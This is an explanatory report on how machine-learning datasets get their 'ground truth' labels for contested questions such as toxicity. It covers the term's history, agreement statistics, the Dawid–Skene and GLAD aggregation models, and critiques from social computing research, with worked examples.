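# Ground truth in human-centred machine learning: what to do when a question has no objectively correct answer

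## What ground truth means, and which questions lack it

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of labels that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and a tumour detector learns from scans that doctors have marked. Developers hold back some of the marked examples, run the trained model on them and count how often its output matches the label. So "95% accurate" means the model matched the labels 95% of the time, which may differ from how often it was right if some labels are wrong.

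That dependence matters a great deal for many of the things developers now ask models to judge. Informed people disagree about whether a comment is toxic, what emotion a face shows or which of two chatbot answers is more helpful, and no outside fact settles who is right. Developers still collect labels for these questions because they need them to train and test models.

### From the ground to the dataset

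Woodhouse (2021), in *On ‘ground’ truth and why we should abandon the term*, uses the Oxford English Dictionary to trace the phrase "ground truth" to a poem of 1833, where it meant a fundamental truth, perhaps after the German *Grundwahrheit*. The technical sense seems to come from military reconnaissance. Woodhouse found it in CIA files from early 1964 about sensors carried by aircraft. To know whether a sensor worked, somebody had to record what was on the ground below. In one file, the ground truth required was hourly weather for the day before the flight, photographs of the targets and an analysis of every exposed material in the area.

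Civilian researchers in remote sensing, the study of the earth from aircraft and satellites, were using the term "ground truth" by 1965. Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, told a United Nations panel that the term had "fallen into disfavor". Hoffer noted that field crews made mistakes, and that so many variables were involved that one could wonder what the truth of a situation was. He preferred "surface observations". In his group's work on water temperature, a two-hour gap between the surface reading and the flight overhead was critical.

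*Procedures for Gathering Ground Truth Information*, a NASA manual (Joyce, 1978), shows the step towards machine learning. It covers the "supervised" classification of satellite images by computer, in which analysts pick patches of land whose cover they know, give the computer the satellite readings for those patches as examples, and let it sort the rest of the image. *Ground Truthing in Digital Technoculture* (Tollmann, 2024) reports that the manual recommended at least three such training sites for each type of land cover. Developers train a toxicity classifier today in broadly the same way, with sentences or photographs in place of patches of land. Tollmann observes that the "ground" has become a metaphor in machine learning, since checking a model no longer involves the earth's surface. By 2021, Woodhouse had counted about 6,000 remote-sensing articles that used the term "ground truth"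 and more than 22,000 in computer science and engineering.

Woodhouse accepts the term "ground truth" only when the question is whether something belongs to a clear category. For example, a person standing in a field can tell whether it is wheat. Elsewhere the term can mislead even physicists. Weather stations in Greenland measure how much sunlight the surface reflects over an area of at most 346 square metres, while one pixel of the satellite image covers about 214,000 square metres. The stations overestimated the reflectivity of the whole pixel by up to 10%. Yet researchers had often blamed such mismatches on the satellite, because they treated the station's reading as ground truth. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) describes the same habit in land-cover mapping, where analysts usually assume without comment that their reference data are perfect.

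*Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (Offenhuber, 2025) draws on conversations with practitioners and a review of recent papers to identify three views of "ground truth" in machine learning. Some writers mean the best available measurement of something outside the dataset. Others mean whatever the annotators, human or automatic, recorded, with no claim about the world. A third group rejects the idea of one truth per item and treats disagreement as useful training information. It is easy to mistake what the annotators recorded for what is true, and a majority opinion about rudeness can then be treated as a physical fact, like the presence of wheat in a field.

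### How a label gets made

Toxicity, for example, is a construct, an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly. A team that wants to label comments for toxicity therefore has to write guidelines, such as marking a comment as toxic if it is rude enough to drive a reasonable reader out of the discussion. This concrete procedure is the operationalisation of the construct. The team then chooses annotators, the people who assign the labels, and gives each comment to several of them.

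Small decisions about how to annotate can change the result. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams. One interviewee's team was labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes and had to decide whether to label single sentences or longer exchanges. The team chose longer exchanges because annotators would agree more often. As a result, a remark about a woman's sex life that was repeated three times in one exchange counted only once, although repetition is part of what sways a listener.

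Suppose ten annotators read this comment under a news story: "People who vote for this deserve what they get." Six label it toxic because it wishes harm on people, while four consider it ordinary political scorn and label it not toxic. The team needs one label, so it aggregates the ten answers, or combines them into one, usually by majority vote. The dataset then lists the comment as toxic without recording the disagreement, just as it would list a death threat that all ten annotators called toxic.

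A dataset with one agreed label per item is called a gold standard, though some researchers keep "gold" for expert labels and call majority labels "silver". Developers train the model on one part of the dataset, so that it learns to flag comments like this one, and test it on the rest. If this comment is in the test part and the model answers "not toxic", the answer is marked wrong, even though four people in ten gave the same one. Several of the people on annotation teams interviewed by Harvey and colleagues believed that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous, but they still had to supply a single label because the next stage of the work required one.

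### What could show the majority wrong

Whether a majority vote is a sensible shortcut depends on what else, if anything, could settle the question.

A fact can settle some questions. Weighing a parcel shows whether it is two kilos, however many people guessed otherwise. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to studying the records that AI systems leave behind, gives the example of whether a system's call to an outside tool succeeded. A program or one careful annotator can check that, and more annotators help only by catching lapses of attention. Much of mathematics and programming can be checked this way too, so developers have a program check a model's answers and train the model on the results.

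In other cases the answer becomes known later. Nobody knows today whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a patient will be back in hospital within a month, but annotators who guess wrong will eventually find out. However, acting on a guess can hide the outcome. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

A diagnosis rests on convention and expertise. The state of the patient's body is a fact, but medical organisations set the threshold for "high" blood pressure and have changed it. Trained people apply such thresholds better than untrained people. Character Lab, an educational organisation, draws on Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's work on noise in human decisions to call this kind of question a matter of judgement: nobody knows the answer for certain, but it is reasonable to expect that there is one and that qualified people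 will not differ much.

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) point out in *Position* that radiologists looking for tumours sometimes disagree with each other and with their own earlier readings of the same image. Other experts disagree because they have no common standard. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), a study of people who evaluate business proposals, experts applied different but reasonable standards to novelty, technical plausibility and the market, so hiring better experts would not remove their disagreement.

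Informed people also disagree about questions that nothing outside their judgements can settle, such as whether something is offensive, beautiful or helpful. Linguists call the purest case "faultless disagreement". If one person calls a rollercoaster scary and another says it was not, neither is in the wrong, as Kaiser and Rudin (2021) put it in *Arguing with experts*. Toxicity is somewhat different, because people who disagree about an insult usually think the other side is mistaken, and some moral philosophers would say that one side really is. But no measurement, later event or professional body that both sides accept will settle the question, so a developer who needs a label faces much the same problem in both cases.

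Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, build this contrast into a statistical model. Where a task has a shared truth, each item has one true label, and an annotator who gives a different one has made an error. For a task such as hate speech detection, the model allows the true label to differ between annotators. They also provide a test of which version fits a given dataset better.

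Real tasks often mix these kinds of question. The labels in a much-used dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms mix fact with convention. They come from a field guide, and whoever prepared them grouped every mushroom of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones. That is a sensible convention for people who pick mushrooms to eat, but, as Högberg and colleagues note, the dataset doesn't record which mushrooms were of unknown edibility. The comment about voters raises four kinds of question. Whether it contains a swear word is a question of fact, and whether readers left the discussion after seeing it is a question of outcome. Whether the guidelines cover contempt for a group of voters is a matter of convention, and whether the contempt is bad enough to count as toxic is a judgement that nothing further settles. Annotators can disagree about any of these questions, but the dataset shows only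 that the labels split six to four.

Such questions take up a good share of annotation research. Of the 346 papers in the review *The Consensus Trap* (2026), 99 deal mainly with subjective tasks such as toxicity, hate speech and sentiment, the largest group. The share is harder to state for language model training. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), programs cannot verify correctness in the vast majority of real-world tasks, but these include questions that do have an answer, such as who won an obscure battle, which a program may be unable to check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a distinction closer to the one in this report. It states that automatic checks work well where an external check exists, and that human feedback remains necessary for tasks that are subjective or depend on context.

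### What agreement measures

Annotation teams usually judge their labels by inter-annotator agreement, or how often annotators give the same label. The raw percentage makes the labels look better than they are, because two people who mark almost everything "not toxic" will agree most of the time even if they don't read the text. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this by measuring how much more often annotators agree than they would by chance.

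Suppose two annotators, A and B, label the same 100 comments:

| | B: toxic | B: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: toxic | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: not toxic | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 60 comments, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each of them says "toxic" 30% of the time. If they handed out labels at random at that rate, both would say "toxic" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the comments and both would say "not toxic" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which makes chance agreement 0.58. Kappa is the improvement over chance, divided by the largest improvement possible:

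κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so this pair achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa also depends on how common toxic comments are. If A and B had agreed on 5 toxic and 75 harmless comments, with the same 20 disagreements, observed agreement would still be 0.80 but kappa would fall to about 0.22. Kappa is one of many measures of agreement (a 2013 count that Harvey and colleagues cite found 22 published), and researchers have not settled what value is good enough.

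Kappa doesn't show why people disagree. Both annotators may have been tired and clicked the wrong button ten times each. Or A may count contempt for voters as toxic but not swearing, while B does the reverse. The table and kappa are the same in both cases. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) stresses that both can happen in one dataset. Harvey and colleagues list further causes, including vague guidelines and items that contain too little information to decide. The remedies differ, since retraining annotators doesn't help if their instructions are unclear.

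Kappa also cannot show who is right, because swapping A and B does not change its value. Two people can have a kappa of 1 even if they misread the guidelines in the same way.

### Human-centred machine learning and five views of its labels

Toxicity labels affect people when a platform uses them to decide whose comments to remove. Human-centred machine learning treats such consequences as part of the engineering problem. *Toward Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning* defines it as "a set of practices for building, evaluating, deploying, and critiquing ML systems" that gives human and social concerns the same weight as technical innovation. The field covers fair and transparent algorithms, decisions that people and models make together, and studies of how deployed systems affect people, including those who never chose to use them. It also covers whether to build a system at all, as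 with software that predicts criminality from mugshots. The labels for that software record whom the police photographed, which depends on local law and on whom officers arrest, but the developer treats them as facts about faces.

Researchers hold five main views of what labels are. The most common in machine learning is that disagreement is error, and the task is to recover the one correct label, the latent truth, behind the ten answers that split six to four on the comment. Many scholars who study how datasets are made argue that people and institutions create ground truth, so we should ask who wrote the guidelines, who hired the annotators and what they needed the labels for. Researchers who draw on social science measurement think they can measure even a contested concept if they define it openly and test whether the labels capture it. Perspectivists want to keep the disagreement in the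 data, storing the comment with a six-to-four split or ten separate judgements. The fifth view is that, because the platform must either leave the comment up or take it down, someone with the authority to choose has to do so, by a rule, a jury or deliberation.

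## The view that disagreement is error

If the comment about voters has one correct label, either the six annotators who called it toxic or the four who did not were wrong. Research on aggregating labels usually assumes that each item has one correct label, as *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) does.

The case for this assumption starts with unreliable labels, which remain in any dataset that keeps every label. Annotators work through long lists of items for little money, and their attention slips. Chew and colleagues give the example of an annotator who correctly marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true and, on a second pass, marks it false. The second answer is an error rather than another perspective. Other annotators misread the instructions, and some cheat. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement,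 note that people may choose labels strategically to earn as much as possible.

If annotators make their mistakes independently, the mistakes tend to cancel. Suppose three annotators are each right about 80% of comments. Their majority vote is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), for a total of 89.6% of comments. With five such annotators, the majority vote is right about 94.2% of comments.

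Majority voting brings a similar gain with real annotators. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, used six datasets for which experts had separately confirmed the right answers. On small photographs with three labels each, the average annotator was right 82% of the time and the majority vote 91%. On the sentiment of film reviews, the figures were 77% and 88.5%. The vote did worse than the average annotator only on music genres, at 70% against 73%. This may be because the average gives someone who labelled a few songs the same weight as someone who labelled hundreds.

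One label per item also lets different teams compare their models, such as toxicity classifiers, by testing them against the same labels. If each team chose the annotators whose views it preferred, a higher score might only mean that the team's annotators agreed more with its classifier.

### Four non-experts for one expert

In 2008 it was still unclear whether untrained people hired online could replace experts in labelling data. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) took five language tasks that experts had already labelled and bought ten new labels per item on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments.

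In one task, annotators rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. The 7,000 ratings cost two dollars in total. The researchers averaged the ratings of several non-experts and checked how closely the average followed the experts' ratings. On average, four non-experts did as well as one expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven, surprise took nine, and ten were not enough for fear.

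In another task, annotators chose which sense of "president" a sentence used. Their majority vote differed from the expert gold standard on one of 177 sentences, which began "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today". The expert label, "head of a company", was wrong, and nine of the ten annotators had rejected it.

That is close to an ideal example for the single-truth view, because the question had a correct answer and the vote produced it. The headlines are a weaker example, because nobody can look up how much surprise a headline contains, and the experts agreed only loosely (one expert's ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with the average of the others). "As good as an expert" here means that the non-experts' average resembled other experts' ratings.

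### The Dawid–Skene model

A majority vote gives careful and careless annotators the same weight. Developers could get better labels if they knew how accurate each annotator was, but measuring accuracy seems to require the correct labels they are trying to find.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way round this for patient records. Several doctors might take a history from the same patient and write down different things, with no true answer on file. Their model estimates the true answers and the doctors' error rates together. For toxicity labels, it assumes the following:

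1. Each comment has one true label, which nobody observes.
2. Each annotator has a table of error rates. It holds how often that person says "toxic" when the comment is toxic, and how often when it is not.
3. Once the true label is fixed, annotators err independently. If one of them gets a toxic comment wrong, that doesn't make it any likelier that another will.

The computer starts with a guess at the true labels, usually the majority vote. It treats the guess as correct and fills in each annotator's table by counting. If 40 of the comments that one annotator saw are toxic according to the guess, and she called 30 of them toxic, her table gets 75%. The computer then uses the tables to work out a new probability for every comment's label:

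P(true label is k, given all the answers) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(y₁ | k) × θ₂(y₂ | k) × …

Here π(k) is the share of comments whose true label is k, and θ₁(y₁ | k) is how often annotator 1 gives the answer y₁ when the true label is k. The computer uses the new probabilities to update the tables, then uses the new tables to update the probabilities, and repeats until the numbers stop changing. Statisticians call this procedure expectation maximisation, or EM, and Dawid and Skene described it as "slow but sure".

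Suppose toxic and harmless comments are equally common. Two annotators who are right 60% of the time call a comment toxic, and one who is right 90% of the time says it is not. Each "toxic" from the first two is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the comment is toxic as if it isn't. The third annotator's "not toxic" is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 times as likely. Multiplying these gives the odds that the comment is toxic:

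1.5 × 1.5 × 1/9 = 2.25 × 1/9 = 0.25

Odds of 0.25 correspond to a probability of 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. A majority vote would label the comment toxic, but the model labels it not toxic because the dissenter is much more accurate than the other two.

The full table matters because an annotator can be biased and still useful, as Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*. If an annotator flags only 40% of toxic comments but just 1% of harmless ones, each "toxic" label from them multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by 0.4/0.01 = 40. Someone who clicks "toxic" nine times in ten without reading multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 = 1, which leaves them unchanged, so the model can cancel out a cheat whom nobody has caught.

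Passonneau and Carpenter tested the model on the task of identifying which dictionary sense of a word a sentence used, with 45 English words and about 1,000 sentences for each. Trained students had already done this task, and on 20 of the words their chance-corrected agreement was below 0.50. The researchers then collected up to 25 labels per sentence from 228 untrained people online. For 42 of the 45 words, the model assigned 80% of the labels a probability above 0.99. Each final label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 for the students' labels. But the probabilities depend on the model's assumptions. If a sentence fits two senses, the model cannot represent that and may still assign one of them a probability of 0.99.

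### Difficult items and expert adjudication

Dawid and Skene's model does not account for some items being harder than others. *Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) adds item difficulty in a model called GLAD. Each annotator has an ability α, each item has an easiness β, and the chance of a correct label is 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)). For an annotator with an ability of 2, that chance is 88% on an item with β = 1 and 55% on one with β = 0.1, which is close to guessing. A wrong answer on a hard item therefore counts less against an annotator than one on an easy item.

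In a simulation where half the images were hard, GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of them, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The researchers also asked people online to tell smiles of enjoyment from social smiles in 160 photographs. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts 78% of the time, against 72% for majority vote. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) has since added item difficulty and guessing to the Dawid–Skene approach.

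The older remedy is adjudication, in which several people label the items separately and then an expert or the whole group settles any disagreements. Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, used it to estimate how much private grant money goes to US universities for research. Three people read 651 short grant descriptions, disagreed on 152 and settled those together. The adjudicated labels gave an estimate of $13.49 billion, $2.20 billion more than the first reader's labels alone. Adjudication is good at catching slips because people recheck the items where someone may have made one, but it misses items that all the labellers misread in the same way.

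### Eight annotators against two

Now suppose that ten careful annotators label 100 comments. All ten call 50 of the comments toxic and 30 harmless. The other 20 are jokes about religion. Eight annotators find all the jokes harmless, and the other two find them all toxic.

The majority vote labels 50 comments toxic and 50 not toxic, with the jokes among the latter. The computer fills in the tables from these labels:

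| | Says "toxic" when the majority label is toxic | Says "toxic" when the majority label is not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight | 100% | 0% |
| Each of the two | 100% | 40% |
| A bored annotator who also flags 20 harmless comments at random | 100% | 40% |

The two annotators who object to the jokes get the same table as a bored annotator. In the next round, the computer weighs eight apparently perfect annotators against two apparently unreliable ones, so the jokes stay "not toxic" and the procedure stops because nothing has changed. If eight people had objected to the jokes and two had not, the scores would have been reversed, because the model measures accuracy by agreement with the other annotators.

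The weighting can even leave a minority worse off than a simple vote would. Suppose only the two who object and one of the eight label the next joke. A majority vote would label it toxic. Under the model, with 99% and 1% in place of the table's 100% and 0%, each "toxic" from the two multiplies the odds that the joke is toxic by 0.99/0.40, or about 2.5, and the single "not toxic" multiplies them by 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01. The odds come to about 0.06, so the model labels the joke "not toxic" with a probability of about 94%. The same arithmetic let the 90% annotator win earlier, but here it overrules two people who read every comment carefully.

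GLAD can go further and flip an annotator's labels. It does this when the person's answers tend to be the reverse of the estimated truth, whether out of malice or from a consistent misunderstanding. Whitehill and colleagues call such annotators "adversarial". In a dataset made up mostly of such jokes, the two annotators' "toxic" could count as evidence for "not toxic".

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulates a larger version of this example. The researchers split 150 simulated annotators 80/20 into two groups, made the groups differ on some of 500 items and drew five labels for each item. As the share of disputed items rose, Dawid–Skene, majority vote and three related methods still recovered the larger group's labels, but their accuracy on the smaller group's labels fell. A model that allows each group its own truth recovered most of both groups' labels. Because the researchers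 built the two truths into the data, the simulation shows what happens when the single-truth assumption fails, but not how often it fails in real datasets.

The jokes example breaks two of the model's assumptions. There may be no single true label for the jokes, and even if there is one, the errors are not independent given that label. The two annotators "err" on exactly the same 20 comments. If each had flagged 20 of the 50 harmless comments at random, the chance of both flagging the same 20 would be less than one in 40 trillion. A developer who checked which comments they had flagged would immediately see that inattention was not the cause, but the error tables alone don't show this.

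Independence can also fail when there is a right answer. Passonneau and Carpenter recall a project in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. In Koomullil's data, three language models all differed from the adjudicated label on 3.8% of the texts, whereas independent errors would have produced 0.2%. Modelling item difficulty, as GLAD does, only partly solves this. In GLAD, a capable annotator's chance of being right falls towards 50% on very hard items but never below it, so the model cannot represent a trick question that most good annotators get wrong.

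### Narrower questions, better guidelines, better annotators

Defenders of the single label can reply that the developer asked a bad question. If the question is whether a joke is "toxic", annotators have to define the word themselves. They will probably agree more about whether the joke insults the followers of a religion. In the study of word senses, for example, the students often chose "fill or meet a want or need" for the verb "meet" where most of the online annotators chose "satisfy a condition or restriction". Neither group was necessarily careless, because the two definitions overlap so much. The next version of the dictionary dropped the second one.

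Teams usually write guidelines, have two or more people label a sample, measure agreement, then revise the guidelines and repeat until agreement is high enough. They also select their annotators. Passonneau and Carpenter admitted only people with a 98% approval rating and 20,000 completed tasks, then compared each person's labels with the current majority and warned or blocked those who did very badly. That last check shares the statistical model's flaw of relying on the majority, and it could have removed the two annotators who objected to the jokes. Snow and colleagues instead weighted annotators by how well they matched a small set of expert labels, which raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points on one task and 3.4 on another. This method depends on the choice of experts rather than on the majority.

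These replies are persuasive up to a point, because much disagreement does come from vague questions. But Koomullil's readers had a written codebook and a narrow question (whether a grant's stated purpose was research, not how the university spent the money), and they still split on 23% of the texts. Narrowing a question may also leave out what mattered. A platform that wanted to know whether the jokes were acceptable now knows only whether they insult a religion's followers. And if the guidelines declare such jokes toxic, annotators will agree because they are applying a policy that somebody chose.

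### Where developers still use it

Researchers in 2026 still use Dawid–Skene, often for questions that have a reasonably clear answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) is about sorting shop products into categories such as fresh apples. In its test, Dawid–Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. The votes were simulated with one true label per product and independent errors, so the test met the model's assumptions by design.

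Some annotators are now language models. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid–Skene to combine two language models' classifications of programmers' comments about their use of AI. When two annotators disagree, their answers alone cannot show which is more reliable, so the researchers used 400 human labels to set the starting error rates. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) uses majority vote and Dawid–Skene as baselines and adds a correction that limits the difference in positive-label rates between demographic groups. It still assumes that each item has one true label.

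Wullschleger and colleagues compared Dawid–Skene and GLAD with models that psychologists developed for scoring exams. The exam models did best on four of the six datasets, though by small margins. The researchers warn that scores of annotators' ability could be biased against those who hold "valid, but non-majority views". They could not measure this bias because they scored every method against a single correct answer for each item.

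## How social computing research came to doubt the gold standard

Researchers worried about valid minority views well before anyone used language models as annotators. Cecilia Alm, a computational linguist, raised the issue in a 2011 opinion paper, *Subjective Natural Language Problems*. She discussed tasks such as recognising emotion in text, which she thought had no real ground truth. She suggested it was more useful to ask whether a label was acceptable than whether it was right, and she doubted that more agreement was always better. The paper contained no experiment, and the field was moving away from her view.

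Gold standards had just become much cheaper. After Snow and colleagues found in 2008 that labels from a few untrained people could replace an expert's, Amazon Mechanical Turk became the usual place to get labels. Many researchers assumed that crowdworkers, the people who do paid tasks on such sites, give much the same labels as anyone else. Sen, Giesel and colleagues called this assumption "turkers for all" and tested it in *Turkers, Scholars, “Arafat” and “Peace”* (2015).

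### Crowdworkers, scholars and specialists

The reason for doubt came from the psychologist Herbert Clark's theory of common ground, the knowledge that people share and know they share. Clark defined a cultural community as a group with shared expertise that other people lack, such as a profession or a religion. Members of different communities should therefore answer some questions differently. For example, scientists would probably file an article about Albert Einstein under famous scientists, while peace activists might also file it under opponents of nuclear weapons.

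Sen and colleagues asked people to judge how closely two concepts are related, because search engines and other programs rely on such estimates. They collected 7,921 judgements from 39 crowdworkers and 72 scholars, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related). Some pairs were general knowledge, such as "plane" and "car". Others came from history, biology and psychology, and for those the researchers treated scholars in the field as a separate group of specialists. They excluded anyone who failed simple checks, such as whether they rated "film" and "movie" as closely related.

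They then averaged each group's ratings and compared how the groups ranked the pairs. A correlation of 1 means two groups ranked the pairs in the same order, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

| Groups compared | 50 general pairs | 150 specialist pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Within one group (estimate) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Crowdworkers and scholars | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Scholars and specialists | – | 0.82 |
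| Crowdworkers and specialists | – | 0.76 |

The crowdworkers were a good substitute for scholars on general knowledge, but they saw far fewer connections than specialists did between specialist terms. They rated 18% of the specialist pairs as 0, compared with 4% for the specialists. Their average rating for the pair "sexuality" and "African history" was 0.60, while the historians' average was 2.80.

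A defender of the single label can reasonably reply that the historians know more, and the study gives this some support. Everyone rated five pairs twice. On specialist pairs, the crowdworkers' second rating differed from their first by 0.54 points on average, compared with 0.26 for specialists. On general pairs, crowdworkers were about as consistent as scholars. So the crowdworkers were probably unsure about the specialist concepts rather than careless, and a developer who wants the right answer could simply hire historians.

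That reply works less well for "Arafat" and "peace". Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1994. Scholars rated the pair 2.38 on average, and crowdworkers rated it 0.33. Sen and colleagues could not explain the gap, but suggested that controversy may affect such ratings. The pair came from WordSim353, the most widely used gold standard for this task. Its annotators had given the pair 6.73 out of 10, so an algorithm that rated it as the crowdworkers did would have scored lower in dozens of published tests. This is only one pair, though, and the researchers picked it out because the gap was so large.

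The choice of gold standard also changed which algorithm looked best. Of the three algorithms the researchers tested, one that combined several others did best on WordSim353. On 50 pairs of psychology concepts, its estimates correlated at 0.67 with the crowdworkers' ratings but only 0.22 with the psychologists'. In each case the researchers had trained it on ratings from the group they tested it against, so training on the wrong people did not cause the gap. Both simpler algorithms did better than it on the psychologists' ratings. A developer who built a search tool for psychologists but tested it on crowdworkers' labels would overestimate how well it worked and might choose the wrong algorithm.

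This result is less certain than the difference between the groups' ratings. It appeared for psychologists but not for historians or biologists, and a standard test of the two correlations fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). A second test compared the errors pair by pair and found a very clear difference. The algorithm came closer to the crowdworkers on 36 pairs and to the psychologists on 11, with three ties. Sen and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop asking how related two concepts are in general and instead report how well an algorithm predicts the answers of a named community.

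### Why researchers who study users noticed

Sen and colleagues judged algorithms by the standards of the people who would use them, as is usual in their field. Human–computer interaction is the study of how people use computers, and social computing is the part of it that deals with groups. Researchers in these fields watch systems in use, so they meet people who reject decisions that were scored as correct in testing.

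*Toward Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning* links this concern to Mark Ackerman's work on collaboration software. Ackerman described a "social-technical gap" between what people need from such software and what engineers can build, because software is "rigid and brittle" and social life is nuanced.

A gold standard can hide such a gap. Suppose 100 comments each split readers six to four, like the comment about voters. A model that always gives the majority label scores 100%, yet each of its decisions seems wrong to four in ten readers. In 2021 Gordon and colleagues published a metric for this difference between test scores and users' reactions.

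### The seven myths

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty reached similar doubts while collecting labels to adapt Watson, IBM's question-answering system, to medicine. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Aroyo and Welty listed seven beliefs about annotation that they considered myths:

1. Every item has one correct interpretation.
2. Disagreement between annotators is bad.
3. Detailed guidelines help.
4. One annotator per item is enough.
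5. Experts label better than other people.
6. All items should count equally.
7. A finished dataset stays valid for ever.

Their main evidence came from a task in which annotators read a sentence with two marked medical terms and chose the relation it expressed between them. One sentence stated that patients with kidney failure who received gadolinium agents, which are used in medical scans, showed signs of the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some annotators chose "causes" and others "side effect". The definition of "causes" required strict causality and that of "side effect" only a possibility, but no one, including experts, could tell from the sentence which it expressed.

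The researchers could also use disagreement to identify vague sentences. All the annotators chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about a sentence saying that, when antibiotics were scarce, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. A careful reader can infer from the second sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, but it doesn't state this directly. Aroyo and Welty wanted to give such sentences less weight in training and testing.

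Stricter guidelines would have raised agreement without making the labels better. The guidelines for an earlier project required annotators to assume that geographic relations never change. Given a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere to get away from the chaos in the capital, annotators following that rule would label her as being in the capital. They would agree with each other, but their answer would contradict a plain reading of the sentence.

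A single annotator could not have revealed any of this. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, the spread of answers stabilised only at about 15 annotators per sentence. They offered little evidence against the last myth beyond the example of Osama bin Laden, whom annotators asked to find mentions of terrorists might have labelled a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001.

The evidence on experts is mixed. The medical experts agreed with each other on only 30% of sentences, and the crowd's most popular answer matched 95% of the labels the experts agreed on. Experts also tended to mark relations they knew to be true even if the sentence did not express them. Average accuracy was 0.81 for the crowd and 0.79 for the experts, but the experts did far better on two summary scores that the article lists without explaining (0.98 and 1.00, against the crowd's 0.73 and 0.74). To report accuracy, Aroyo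 and Welty still needed a set of labels to treat as correct.

Their claim that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative" went further than their evidence. Whether gadolinium agents cause the disease is a medical question with an answer. The annotators could not settle which relation one sentence expressed, given two definitions that people don't distinguish in ordinary writing. That is a good reason to doubt the labels for that sentence, but it doesn't make the medical facts relative.

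### Item, annotator and label

Aroyo and Welty's more lasting contribution was a way to analyse where disagreement comes from. They adapted a triangle that Ogden and Richards had drawn in 1923 to explain meaning, whose corners are a sign, the person who interprets it and the thing it refers to. In annotation these become the item, the annotator and the label, and any of the three can cause disagreement. The sentence may be vague, the annotator may be careless, or two labels may overlap, as "causes" and "side effect" do. The single-truth models usually attribute disagreement to the annotator, although GLAD also models item difficulty.

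Their method, CrowdTruth, has a measure for each corner. It starts by counting how many annotators chose each label for an item. The score of a label is its count divided by the length of the whole list of counts, treated as a vector:

score(label) = n(label) / √(n₁² + n₂² + …)

For one medical sentence, four annotators chose "causes", three chose "associated with" and four chose "other". The vector of these counts has length √(16 + 9 + 16) ≈ 6.4, and dividing each count by that length gives scores of 0.62, 0.47 and 0.62. The sentence's clarity is its highest score, 0.62. Another sentence had a clarity of 1 because all 13 of its annotators chose the same label.

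CrowdTruth measures how often two labels are applied to the same sentence, to show which labels people confuse. It also measures how closely each annotator's answers match everyone else's on the same items, and how often each pair of annotators agree. It leaves out the vaguest sentences before assessing annotators, so that nobody looks careless merely because they were given unclear sentences. An annotator counts as low quality only if they keep disagreeing with the crowd and don't generally agree with anyone else. Aroyo and Welty report that these measures were more than 90% effective at identifying low-quality annotators.

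That second condition could help the two annotators who object to jokes about religion, whom Dawid and Skene's model could not distinguish from a bored annotator. The two agree with each other on all 100 comments, while no one agrees with the bored annotator on all of them. A developer can easily see this difference in the table of pairs.

A developer who looks only at averages may still miss it. If the bored annotator joins the other ten, each of the two objectors agrees with their colleagues 82% of the time on average, and the bored annotator 79%. The clarity score has a similar weakness, since a joke that splits annotators eight to two gets 8/√68 ≈ 0.97, almost the same as a unanimous item. An annotator who is alone in a reasonable view still looks the same as one who isn't paying attention.

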